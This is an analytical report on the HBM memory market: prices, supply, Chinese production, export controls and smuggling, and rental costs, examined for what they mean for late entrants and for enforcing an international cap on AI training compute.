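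Forecasts that prices would soon ease have done badly over the past year. This is weak evidence about the 2030s, because forecasters made similar mistakes near the top of earlier booms. HBM prices seem more likely than not to fall at some point between 2028 and 2031, but slower scaling and rising costs make a return to 2023 prices doubtful.

### How much HBM training uses

All these forecasts assume that no treaty interferes. To judge the effect of a cap, it would help to know how much HBM is used for training runs that the cap would forbid.

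Epoch AI estimates total HBM bandwidth by multiplying the number of AI chips of each type shipped each quarter by that type's bandwidth. The main difficulty is that Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch inferred the mix from news reports and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive. Epoch puts the total at 68 to 75 million TB per second. It found that this total grows 4.1-fold a year, which means buyers received about three-quarters of the bandwidth within the last year.

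Capped runs need very little of the world's HBM bandwidth. The 325 H100s that can finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 90 days have a combined bandwidth of about 1,090 TB per second, or 0.0015% of the world total. A 10^25 run takes 0.015%, and a 10^27 run about 1.5%. A hundred developers could train at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP at the same time using about 0.15% of the total, while a hundred simultaneous runs at 10^27 would need about 1.5 times the bandwidth that exists.

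The first equipment at Yongin Y1 would process 20,000 wafers a month. If each wafer supplies 300 dies that end up in working stacks, that is enough for 500,000 12-layer stacks a month, or 62,500 accelerators with eight stacks each. At that rate, Y1 could make the memory for the 143 B300s in a 10^24 run in under two hours, and for the 143,000 in a 10^27 run in a little over two months.

The share of HBM used for training runs above a cap is unknown. Epoch's data cover how many chips were shipped but not how their owners use them, and no public estimate seems to divide HBM between training and serving users. Developers also move chips between the two uses, and reinforcement learning mixes them within a single run. Under a cap, developers could still run experiments and any number of training runs below the limit. A cap would therefore free less HBM than training uses in total, and a cap of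 10^27 FLOP would free less than one of 10^24.

### If services take over the chips

Developers who had to stop their largest runs could use the same chips to serve customers. HBM would then stay scarce if services grew quickly enough. The time until services fill all the existing chips is

months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − share)) ÷ ln(yearly growth),

where the share is the part of all HBM that worked on forbidden runs, and the growth is the factor by which services' demand multiplies in a year.

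Orders for new memory would fall by more than this share. If total demand was growing 4.1-fold a year, buyers would have added 3.1 units of bandwidth for every unit they own. If half of today's chips switch from training to services, and services keep growing 4.1-fold, services will need 2.05 units in a year for every unit buyers own today. Buyers then need to add only 1.05 units, about a third of what they would have ordered. The table shows the same calculation for other shares and for demand that only doubles each year.

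| Share of HBM in forbidden runs | Time to fill existing chips, 4.1-fold growth | Fall in first-year orders | Time to fill existing chips, twofold growth | Fall in first-year orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 months | 26% | 4 months | 40% |
| 50% | 6 months | 66% | 12 months | 100% |
| 80% | 14 months | 100% | 28 months | 100% |

The calculation leaves out the backlog of customers who want HBM and cannot get it. Samsung said in April that it was filling a smaller share of its orders than ever, so other buyers would take some of what AI developers gave up. If the forbidden runs use about a fifth of all HBM, the backlog might keep prices high. If they use half, a cap would probably end the shortage for at least a year, even without any loss of confidence in AI.

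A cap could also raise demand for serving models. Developers barred from training larger models would have more incentive to let existing ones reason for longer or to run many copies at once. But if companies had to replace their current models with smaller ones trained below the cap, each answer would need less memory.

### If investment collapses

Much of the spending on data centres rests on the expectation that future models will be far more capable and earn far more. A strict cap could destroy that expectation. Companies might then stop building, even if their present services kept growing.

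HBM prices would fall for the same reason as in earlier busts, because factories would be opening as orders disappeared. Makers could move wafers back to ordinary DRAM, but that would spread the glut to ordinary DRAM too. If HBM orders halved, the freed wafers would raise the supply of ordinary DRAM by about a sixth. That would be most of an extra year's growth, since Micron expected the industry's output of bits to grow by 20 to 25% in 2026. Data centres also buy large amounts of ordinary server memory, and demand for that would fall too.

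HBM needs three times as much silicon per gigabit as ordinary DRAM. If ordinary DRAM returned to 30 cents per gigabit and stacking cost another 30 cents, HBM could sell for about $1.20 per gigabit, which is about 70% less than TrendForce's average for 2027.

Long-term contracts would slow the fall in prices for some buyers. Customers whose contracts set minimum prices would have to keep paying them until 2030 or 2031, or give up their deposits. Some would resell memory they no longer needed, which would push prices down further for buyers without contracts. A newcomer could then pay less than the established firms, the reverse of the situation in 2026.

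Low prices would not last for the whole of a 20-year cap. Makers would cancel plants they had not yet built, and some DRAM capacity would probably close. If demand later recovered, the industry would enter the next shortage with less capacity. Over 20 years, the cost of making HBM matters more to prices than any one boom or bust. Micron forecasts rising costs per bit, which suggests that the old decline of 15% a year may not return soon.

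### If states also limit chip production

States that doubted they could find hidden data centres might limit how many accelerators anyone may make, as well as capping training. HBM makers have hardly any customers other than accelerator makers, so a production limit would reduce HBM sales almost directly. The price of HBM would then fall towards the cost of making it.

But accelerators would not become cheaper. An accelerator with eight HBM4 stacks contains about $10,400 of memory at 2027 prices, so a 70% fall would save its designer about $7,300. The designer has no reason to pass that saving on if it has a fixed number of chips to sell and more buyers than chips. Used accelerators would also gain value. Cheap HBM would help a late entrant only if it could also get processors and packaging outside the limit.

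The wording of the limit would also affect memory demand. If states limited the total FLOP/s that companies may produce, designers could still improve their products by adding HBM to each chip, much as Nvidia did with the H20 under export rules. A limit on the number of HBM stacks would prevent this by restricting memory directly.

### Growth of services and the date of the cap

Without production limits, HBM prices after a cap depend mostly on whether AI services can keep growing once models stop improving through larger training runs. If customers keep finding new uses for existing models, HBM stays expensive for some years. If revenue depends on each new generation of models, the memory market probably collapses, and a capped training run becomes cheaper just as the treaty takes effect.

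The timing of a cap matters almost as much. If it took effect in early 2027, makers could still delay equipment for Yongin Y1 and Idaho 1 and leave Y2 unbuilt, so supply would shrink along with demand. By 2030, most of the plants in the table should be producing, and their owners would have good reason to keep running them even at low prices. HBM supply would be much larger by then, and the contracts that hold up its price would have fewer years left.

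## Whether late entrants can obtain the memory they need

A late entrant that can afford HBM still can't buy it if the makers have nothing left to sell or the law forbids the sale. The world makes far more HBM than any one capped run needs, so access depends mostly on who will sell to the entrant and how long it has to wait.

### How much of the world's HBM a run takes up

Digital Citizen's *SK hynix Warns 2027 Could Bring the Memory Industry's Worst Supply Shortage* puts 2026 HBM shipments at 12 billion gigabytes for Samsung and 18 billion for SK Hynix. The unit should almost certainly be gigabits. Thirty billion gigabytes would be enough for about 100 million B300s, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, which uses 52% of the world's HBM, will make only 5.9 million chips in 2026. Thirty billion gigabits is 3.75 billion GB, which is close to the total of about 3.3 billion GB that Epoch's figures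 imply if every Nvidia chip carries 288 GB.

The table shows the share of this output needed for a cluster of B300s that finishes a capped run in 90 days. The last column shows how long Nvidia takes to make the cluster's chips at its 2026 rate.

| Cap | B300s needed | HBM in them | Share of 2026 output | Nvidia's production time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 143 | 41,000 GB | 0.001% | 13 minutes |
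| 10^25 FLOP | 1,430 | 410,000 GB | 0.01% | 2 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 143,000 | 41 million GB | 1.1% | 9 days |

Including Micron's output would make these shares about a fifth smaller. A run also doesn't use up the memory, since the same chips can start another job after 90 days. At the two lower caps, a worldwide shortage can make memory expensive but can hardly leave a determined buyer without any. At the 10^27 cap, the buyer needs a noticeable part of a year's output and must compete with the largest AI companies for it.

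### Renting, buying and building

HBM makers sell nearly all their output to companies that design accelerators. These companies sell finished accelerators, mostly to cloud firms and large AI developers, and the cloud firms rent them out. A late entrant that rents or buys accelerators therefore never has to deal with an HBM maker.

Renting is the easiest route, because the memory is already in a data centre. A 10^24 run needs 143 B300s, about two of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and the renter only has to outbid other customers for three months' use of them. A 10^27 run needs 143,000, which probably only a handful of companies could rent out at once, so the entrant would need the consent of one of them, and perhaps of its government.

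According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. If HBM follows the same distribution, a 10^27 run would take up about a twelfth of the HBM bandwidth outside the United States and China, and a 10^24 run about one part in 12,000.

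An entrant that buys new accelerators has to wait for delivery. Digital Citizen notes that buyers of consumer memory have less bargaining power than data centre companies. A customer that wants 143 accelerators probably has similarly little, though its order is small enough to fill from a reseller's stock.

Building accelerators is much harder. A new chip designer needs an HBM maker to test memory with its chip and reserve output for the designer. The makers have already sold most of their HBM for 2027, so a newcomer might find little available before 2028. The wait could be longer, since SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects demand to exceed the company's capacity beyond 2030. Even AMD, an established customer, reportedly pays SK Hynix a quarter more for HBM than Nvidia does.

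A 10^24 run needs only about 1,100 stacks of memory, too few to justify designing a chip for that run alone. Designing one makes sense for a state or firm that wants many more chips or expects others to refuse to sell to it.

Several smaller designers tried to expand in 2026 and ran into the shortage. Cambricon, a Beijing company, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips that year. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes HBM as a bottleneck, along with factory capacity at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that by September Cambricon had raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20 to 30% in two months, and that its smaller rivals MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had made similar increases.

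Even Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, raised the price of its Ascend 950DT accelerator by 20 to 50% over the same two months, to more than $37,000. But all four companies face export controls as well as the shortage, so designers elsewhere have probably had an easier time.

### US export controls and China's stockpile

The United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced HBM to China in December 2024. The rules also apply to the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies prepared by buying 13 million 16 GB stacks. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, 11.4 million came from Samsung, which shipped 7 million in the month between the rules' announcement and the date they took effect.

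Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so China's stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of these chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected China to use up the stockpile by the end of 2025. In Epoch's model, it runs out in 2026.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies HBM as the main limit on Huawei's output, ahead of processors. The Chinese government seems to agree. In trade talks, it asked for looser HBM rules rather than for chipmaking machines or access to TSMC, according to The Decoder.

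China can still get some HBM inside finished accelerators. Since February 2026, the United States has let Nvidia sell small numbers of H200s to some Chinese customers. Huxiu's *Huawei doesn't have enough AI chips to sell* (2026) puts these sales at less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data centre revenue in the quarter to July. Even $89 million, a tenth of that upper bound, would easily pay for the 325 H200s that a 10^24 run needs. The controls therefore limit China's AI industry as a whole much more than a single run at the lowest cap.

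Other HBM reaches China illegally. In *HBM smuggling*, Stan (2026) quotes a Shenzhen broker who says a unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year ago. That is roughly nine times the 2026 contract price of a 36 GB stack. The account relies on anonymous dealers, and Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules. But Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) also cites sources who say HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more. At $4,000 each, the four stacks in a 950DT would make up over 40% of the accelerator's price.

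### CXMT's progress in HBM

China's best chance of making its own HBM is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. In October 2025, TechNode's *China's leading DRAM maker CXMT targets up to $42 billion valuation* reported that CXMT would start mass-producing HBM3 in 2026. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported that technical trouble had delayed the start to the second half of that year.

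By the end of August 2026, CXMT was making small quantities of the more advanced HBM3E. Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* adds that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing it for products in 2027. In late October, a source told Reuters that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30% of its output met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, so CXMT has to make roughly three times as much memory to get the same amount that works. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

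The Investor cites an estimate that CXMT is three to five years behind the leaders. On November 25, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

Forecasts of Chinese output in 2026 differ by more than a factor of two:

- SemiAnalysis expected 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.
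- Epoch expects CXMT and a smaller maker, XMC, to supply Huawei with enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, using a version with 96 GB.
- AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* expected about 7 million units, enough for 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

The highest forecast assumes that 70% of the units produced work. (It calls the 7 million units dies, but the calculation is correct only if they are whole stacks.) At the 25% that Reuters' sources suggest, the same production would supply about 220,000 accelerators, close to the other two forecasts. Even these figures may be too high for 2026. Epoch assumes five months from the start of a wafer to a finished chip, and given CXMT's late start, much of its HBM will probably not reach accelerators until 2027.

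After that, output could grow quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

### Huawei's own memory

The 950DT, one of two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950, uses HBM that delivers 4 TB per second. Huawei presents this memory as its own but, as Downing reports, doesn't name the source. Huawei will describe an HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027, according to Sumahon's *Huawei's new design of HBM for AI* (2026), but a design still has to be manufactured. Stan cites a report that Huawei has told customers its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some customers to find the HBM themselves.

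The 950PR avoids the problem by using 128 GB of slower memory, which delivers 1.6 TB per second. Its processor is the same as the 950DT's. Epoch thinks the memory is similar to LPDDR and that CXMT may supply it. Huawei designed the chip for reading prompts, which takes many operations per byte read from memory.

Pretraining also does many operations per byte. The 950PR performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s, so its ridge point is 625 FLOP per byte, slightly above the H100's 590. Memory bandwidth should therefore limit the 950PR about as rarely as it limits the H100, and the 950PR has 60% more memory capacity. Reinforcement learning would slow down more, because generating text depends on memory bandwidth and the 950PR has only half the H100's. Still, a state may not need HBM for pretraining, which is the main part of a capped run.

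### How many capped runs China's chips could do

Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with the combined speed of 880,000 H100s. The next table groups the Ascends by the source of their memory and shows how many capped runs each group could do at once if every run took 90 days at 40% utilization.

| Memory | Ascends | Equivalent in H100s | Runs at 10^24 | Runs at 10^25 | Runs at 10^27 |
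|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1,200 | 120 | 1.2 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 | 370 | 37 | 0.4 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 120 | 12 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 2,700 | 270 | 2.7 |

Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, but the totals hardly depend on it. Even without foreign HBM, one year's production is enough for well over a thousand simultaneous runs at MIRI's cap and for one at 10^27.

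Utilization is a more serious uncertainty. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers. If the chips reached only 10% utilization, the number of possible runs at each size would fall by three-quarters. China could still do almost 700 runs at 10^24, but a 10^27 run would need more than a year's production of chips to finish in 90 days.

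A 10^27 run also has to connect far more chips than a 10^25 run. It would take about 640,000 Ascend 950s at 40% utilization. Huawei planned to ship a system in late 2026 that links 8,192 of them. That is more than a 10^25 run needs, but a 10^27 run would take almost 80 such systems.

Developers in China also have to compete for Huawei's Ascend chips. Xu Zhijun, the company's rotating chairman, said in October that supply was far short of domestic demand. A government that wanted a capped run could give it priority, and a 10^24 run would need only 0.04% of the year's chips. A private startup would have to pay the higher prices or wait.

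Epoch itself is more pessimistic about Huawei because it compares the company with Nvidia. Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and about 1% as much in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. But under a cap, a late entrant doesn't have to match Nvidia's output. That 1% would be about a million H100-equivalents a year, enough for three simultaneous runs at 10^27.

Epoch also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a year, enough for 37 to 55 runs at 10^27. The controls may therefore delay a Chinese run at the highest cap by a few years, but they are unlikely to prevent one throughout a 20-year agreement.

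### Using the three suppliers to enforce an agreement

States could use the small number of HBM makers to enforce a cap. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors can monitor chip production because three companies make HBM, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. In the system they describe, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and stop production at any factory they can't track. In its treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, MIRI suggests starting with HBM and processor production, and adds that large HBM capacity makes today's AI chips easy to recognize.

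Such a system would also determine who gets memory. Under the rules in these notes, members of the treaty could normally buy AI chips from each other, but nobody could sell chips or chipmaking equipment to a state outside it. Equipment sales between members would face stricter limits than chip sales, because a state might join, build factories and then leave. A late entrant inside the treaty would keep its access to accelerators, though only in monitored facilities. One outside couldn't legally buy chips, but it could still rent monitored ones in member states unless those states banned that too. MIRI regards this as an incentive to join.

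The American controls show how a notice period can weaken such a rule. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in the last month before the controls took effect were enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about two simultaneous runs at 10^27. An agreement would have to take effect quickly or count purchases made during the negotiations.

Small thefts are a problem at the lowest cap. Samsung and SK Hynix make the equivalent of about 100 million 36 GB stacks a year, and a 10^24 run needs B300s containing only one in every 91,000 of those stacks. A thief who took loose stacks would still need processors and a packaging plant, so finished accelerators are the more likely target. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that stealing chips in transit gets easier as the required number falls, but they think tracking would still work in principle. A 10^27 run would require diverting about one stack in 91 from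 a year's output, which inspectors should notice.

Monitoring new HBM also does not cover the memory in existing accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. About 3.4 million of these are outside China and belong to smaller companies or unknown owners, and a 10^24 FLOP training run needs a few hundred chips.

Memory outside the three companies' control will matter more over time. A rule that defined AI chips by their HBM alone would miss the 950PR, so an agreement's definition would also have to include arithmetic speed. If CXMT expands as analysts expect, inspectors will have to monitor a fourth large HBM maker, which they can do only if China lets them into its factories.

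## What memory adds to the price of a capped run

A late entrant will usually rent its accelerators, so the price of a capped run is chip-hours multiplied by the hourly rent. At 40% utilization in 16-bit format, a 10^24 FLOP run takes about 702,000 H100-hours or 309,000 B300-hours. Rents have risen steeply since late 2025, along with memory prices, but the higher cost of memory directly accounts for only a small part of the increase in rents.

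### Rents since 2023

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40% in five months, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud providers and customers every month, and these figures are the midpoints of fairly wide ranges. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that H100 rents had been falling since 2023 and that the rise only returned them to their spring 2024 level.

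That history ends in April 2026, and later measures are not quite comparable. Jung's *AI chip shortage makes even Nvidia's old H100 scarce* (2026) gives the rate on the trading platform Ornn as $3.28 on September 7, up from $2.69 a month earlier. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that advertised prices in mid-October were well above what customers paid. For November, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives medians of cloud providers' online prices, both for reserved chips and for chips rented on demand, without a commitment. The most recent figure comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

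| Date | Measure | H100 price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | one-year contract | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | one-year contract | $2.20–2.50 |
| October 2025 | one-year contract | $1.45–1.95 |
| April 2026 | one-year contract | $2.10–2.70 |
| September 7, 2026 | Ornn | $3.28 |
| Mid-October 2026 | transactions | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | advertised | $3.53 |
| November 2026 | posted, reserved | $3.26 |
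| November 2026 | posted, on demand | $3.92 |
| November 28, 2026 | implied rental price | $2.95 |

So an hour on an H100 costs about as much as it did in early 2023. A 10^24 FLOP run on H100s would have cost about $1.2 million at the October 2025 contract price, but it costs $2.1 million to $2.3 million at $2.95 to $3.26 an hour.

Rents for newer chips rose too. Sarı's on-demand median for the B300 reached $9.32 in November, up from $7.98 in August (quoted from the same index by Akash Network, 2026). The market then began to weaken. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips, and the *#B300 News* page of Anue, a Taiwanese financial news site, reports that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, their first monthly fall. New US limits on remote use by Chinese companies had left sellers seeking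 other customers for thousands of B300s. SpaceX, which rents out part of its data centres, cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026).

### Performance per dollar

Over the long run, buyers of new chips have gotten better value than these rents suggest. Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of AI chips sold each quarter and divides by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. At that rate, the price of a fixed amount of computing falls by a third each year. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

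A longer comparison gives a similar rate. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance after nine years.

The 49% figure is probably too optimistic for a capped run in 16-bit format. Epoch scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed by the number of bits used for each value. A B300 does 4-bit arithmetic six times as fast as 16-bit, so it scores 1.5 times as high in 4-bit. Epoch puts the GB300's performance per dollar at 2.33 times the H100's. If that score uses the 4-bit speed, a developer who trains in 16-bit gets only about 1.6 times the H100's performance per dollar.

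Renters have received even less of the gain. At Sarı's median on-demand prices, a B300 costs 2.4 times as much to rent as an H100 and does 16-bit arithmetic 2.3 times as fast, so an operation costs about the same on either chip. With a reservation, an operation is about a third cheaper on the B300.

Still, a cap might last 20 years, and a doubling of rents cancels less than two years of progress at Epoch's rate. The 2026 rise delays cheap capped runs only briefly unless hardware stops getting cheaper.

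### How much of the rise memory explains

An H100 in service since 2023 needs no new HBM, so its owner's costs did not rise with memory prices. More expensive memory can raise the H100's rental price only by making new chips more expensive or harder to get.

Rising HBM prices had very little effect on the cost of a new H100. The chip carries 80 GB, worth about $1,100 at the average contract price for 2026. The largest price rise analysts expected that year, 22%, would add about $200 per chip. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is less than one cent an hour, while the hourly rent on a one-year contract rose by 65 cents.

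Ordinary server memory added more. A server with eight accelerators may hold about 2 TB of it, which costs about $32,000 at the average DRAM price of the third quarter of 2026, up from $3,000 to $5,000 before the shortage. The difference is about 10 cents an hour per accelerator, or 15% of the 65-cent rise. This estimate is on the high side, because DRAM was cheaper in March than in the third quarter.

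Server makers added to the increase. SemiAnalysis found that they raised their prices by much more than their component costs had risen, to protect their margins. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which left customers competing for the chips already in service.

Demand was also growing quickly. SemiAnalysis points to Anthropic's annualized revenue, which nearly tripled in a quarter to more than $25 billion, and to AI agents and image generators, which use far more computing than chatbots. By March, customers could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 on a contract of any length. The investor Tunguz notes that the B200's rent rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks that spring, and that its jumps since September 2025 coincided with major model releases. The timing is weak evidence on its own, because releases are so frequent that some jumps would match one by chance.

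Owners of old chips kept raising prices later in the year. Between August and October, Amazon's cloud service raised its prepaid H100 rate by 15% and Runpod raised one of its rates by 21%, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated). Nebius raised its H100 price by 17% on October 1.

The difference in rent increases between short and long contracts also suggests a temporary shortage rather than a lasting rise in costs. From May to November 2026, spot rents for the B200 rose 28%, while rents on 12-month contracts rose 22% and those on 24-month contracts 14%, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in TMTPost's *Nvidia B200 spot rents up 28% in six months*. More expensive hardware should raise rents on long contracts about as much as on short ones, since the owner has to recover the hardware's cost either way.

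HBM may have mattered more by limiting the number of new accelerators. If companies can't build enough of them, customers bid up the rent of every chip, including old ones. Some of the premium on accelerators would then come from scarce memory, even though cloud companies and Nvidia collect most of it. Consistent with this, rents fell in November when more chips came onto the market, even though HBM makers had just signed contracts for 2027 at much higher prices.

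The H200 is in effect an H100 with 61 GB more memory and higher bandwidth, so the difference in their rental prices suggests what renters will pay for memory. Sarı's on-demand median for the H200 is $4.61 an hour, 69 cents more than for the H100. On November 28, the gap in EconoTimes' figures was $3.93. The extra 61 GB costs about $850 at the 2026 contract average, or 2.4 cents an hour over four years. Renters therefore pay at least 29 times what the extra memory costs, probably because it is useful for running finished models.

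A late entrant can avoid this premium if its training program fits in the H100's memory. At the November 28 prices, a 10^24 FLOP run costs $2.1 million on H100s and $4.8 million on H200s.

### The rental price of a capped run

Large customers often negotiate unposted prices with cloud companies, and many of these deals are priced by the megawatt rather than by the chip. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects such deals from company disclosures. Contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt, three-year contracts more than $20 million, and five-year contracts $9.7 million to $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, or 480 per megawatt. At that ratio, the short contracts cost about $9.50 per chip-hour, close to Sarı's on-demand median, and the five-year contracts cost $2.31 to $4.45.

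The table multiplies these rents by the chip-hours for each cap.

| Terms | Price per B300-hour | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year contract | $2.31–4.45 | $0.7–1.4 million | $7–14 million | $0.7–1.4 billion |
| Reserved, posted median | $5.02 | $1.5 million | $15 million | $1.5 billion |
| On demand, posted median | $9.32 | $2.9 million | $29 million | $2.9 billion |
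| Implied price, November 28 | $10.85 | $3.3 million | $33 million | $3.3 billion |

MIRI's estimate of around a million dollars for a 10^24 FLOP run is thus still about right for a developer with a long contract. A developer who rents on demand and trains in 16-bit format pays about three times as much. Training in 4-bit format at the same utilization would cut every figure in the table to a sixth of its value.

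The lower rents require a commitment longer than 90 days. This is not much of an obstacle at 10^24 FLOP, because a developer can rent 36 B300s for a year instead of 143 for three months. The 36 chips hold 10.4 TB of memory, seven times what the weights, gradients and optimizer state need.

At 10^27 FLOP, the figures are much less certain. The run needs 143,000 chips and about 300 megawatts, and no one could rent that many chips on demand at the posted price. A five-year contract of that size would cost about $20 billion at $13.45 million per megawatt a year, the average for the cloud company Nscale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build, so 300 megawatts would cost about $15 billion. The developer could use the cluster for about 20 capped runs in five years, or rent it out between runs.

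### What a doubling of the HBM price adds

Hart's prices for an HBM4 stack rise from about $600 in 2026 to $1,300 in 2027. If each of a B300's eight stacks rose by the same $700, the chip would cost $5,600 more to make. A 10^24 FLOP run would use 143 of these chips for 90 days, or 6.2% of a four-year service life, so the increase would add $49,000 to the cost of the run.

That overstates the rise for a B300, which uses HBM3E, because the price of an HBM3E stack rises by only about $260. But Nvidia might raise its selling price in proportion to its costs, by about $3.50 for every extra dollar.

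| Rise per stack | Passed on | Extra rent per B300-hour | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $260 (HBM3E) | at cost | 6 cents | $18,000 | $180,000 | $18 million |
| $260 (HBM3E) | with Nvidia's margin | 21 cents | $64,000 | $640,000 | $64 million |
| $700 (HBM4) | at cost | 16 cents | $49,000 | $490,000 | $49 million |
| $700 (HBM4) | with Nvidia's margin | 56 cents | $173,000 | $1.7 million | $173 million |

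These amounts would add 1 to 11% to a reserved rent of $5.02. The highest is unlikely, because Nvidia expects its margin to shrink as memory gets more expensive. Akash Network predicts that rents for newer hardware will rise 10 to 20% in 2027, but it sells computing and benefits if customers commit early. The B300's median on-demand rent rose by $1.34 in the three months to November, more than twice the largest increase in the table.

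### The price if everything except HBM were free

Suppose that processors, packaging, servers, buildings and electricity cost nothing, and the developer had to pay only for HBM. The run would then cost

chips × stacks per chip × price per stack × days of the run ÷ days of service life.

For a 10^24 FLOP run with stacks at $600, memory adds 143 × 8 × $600 × 90 ÷ 1,460, or about $42,000. At $1,300 a stack, it adds about $92,000. The table applies the formula to other prices and conditions.

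| Memory-only cost | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E at its 2026 price, $430 | $30,000 | $300,000 | $30 million |
| HBM3E at its 2027 price, about $690 | $49,000 | $490,000 | $49 million |
| HBM4 at its 2026 price, $600 | $42,000 | $420,000 | $42 million |
| HBM4 at its 2027 price, $1,300 | $92,000 | $920,000 | $92 million |
| Unofficial price in Shenzhen, $4,000 | $280,000 | $2.8 million | $280 million |
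| $1,300 plus Nvidia's margin | $320,000 | $3.2 million | $320 million |
| $1,300, half of the FLOP on reinforcement learning | $170,000–280,000 | $1.7–2.8 million | $170–280 million |
| $1,300 with both | $600,000–970,000 | $6.0–9.7 million | $600–970 million |

HBM has no active spot market, so the $4,000 that a Shenzhen broker quoted for smuggled HBM3E is the nearest thing to a spot price. The reinforcement learning rows assume 5% utilization while the model generates text, which makes the whole run take 1.9 to 3 times as many chip-hours as pretraining alone. Newer chips generate text much faster than the H100, so the figures in these rows are probably too high for B300s.

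None of these costs would prevent a state from doing a 10^24 FLOP run. Even a hundred times the basic floor would be $4 million to $9 million, a small item in most national budgets. At 10^27 FLOP, a cost of $42 million to $92 million would stop most startups, but many states and large companies could pay it.

The assumed four-year service life may be too short. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers have renewed H100 contracts through 2028, when the oldest of those chips will have been in use for five years or more. A six-year life would lower the floor by a third. If the life stays at four years but the chips are idle a quarter of the time and their owner borrows the purchase price at 10% interest, the floor rises by about 60%.

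No accelerator combines the B300's speed with HBM4, so the HBM4 rows are hypothetical. Rubin uses HBM4, and its 16-bit arithmetic is about 1.8 times as fast as the B300's. A 10^24 FLOP run therefore needs only 80 Rubin chips, whose memory would cost $24,000 at the 2026 price and $51,000 at the 2027 price. With either chip, memory for the run would realistically cost at least about $50,000 at 2027 contract prices.

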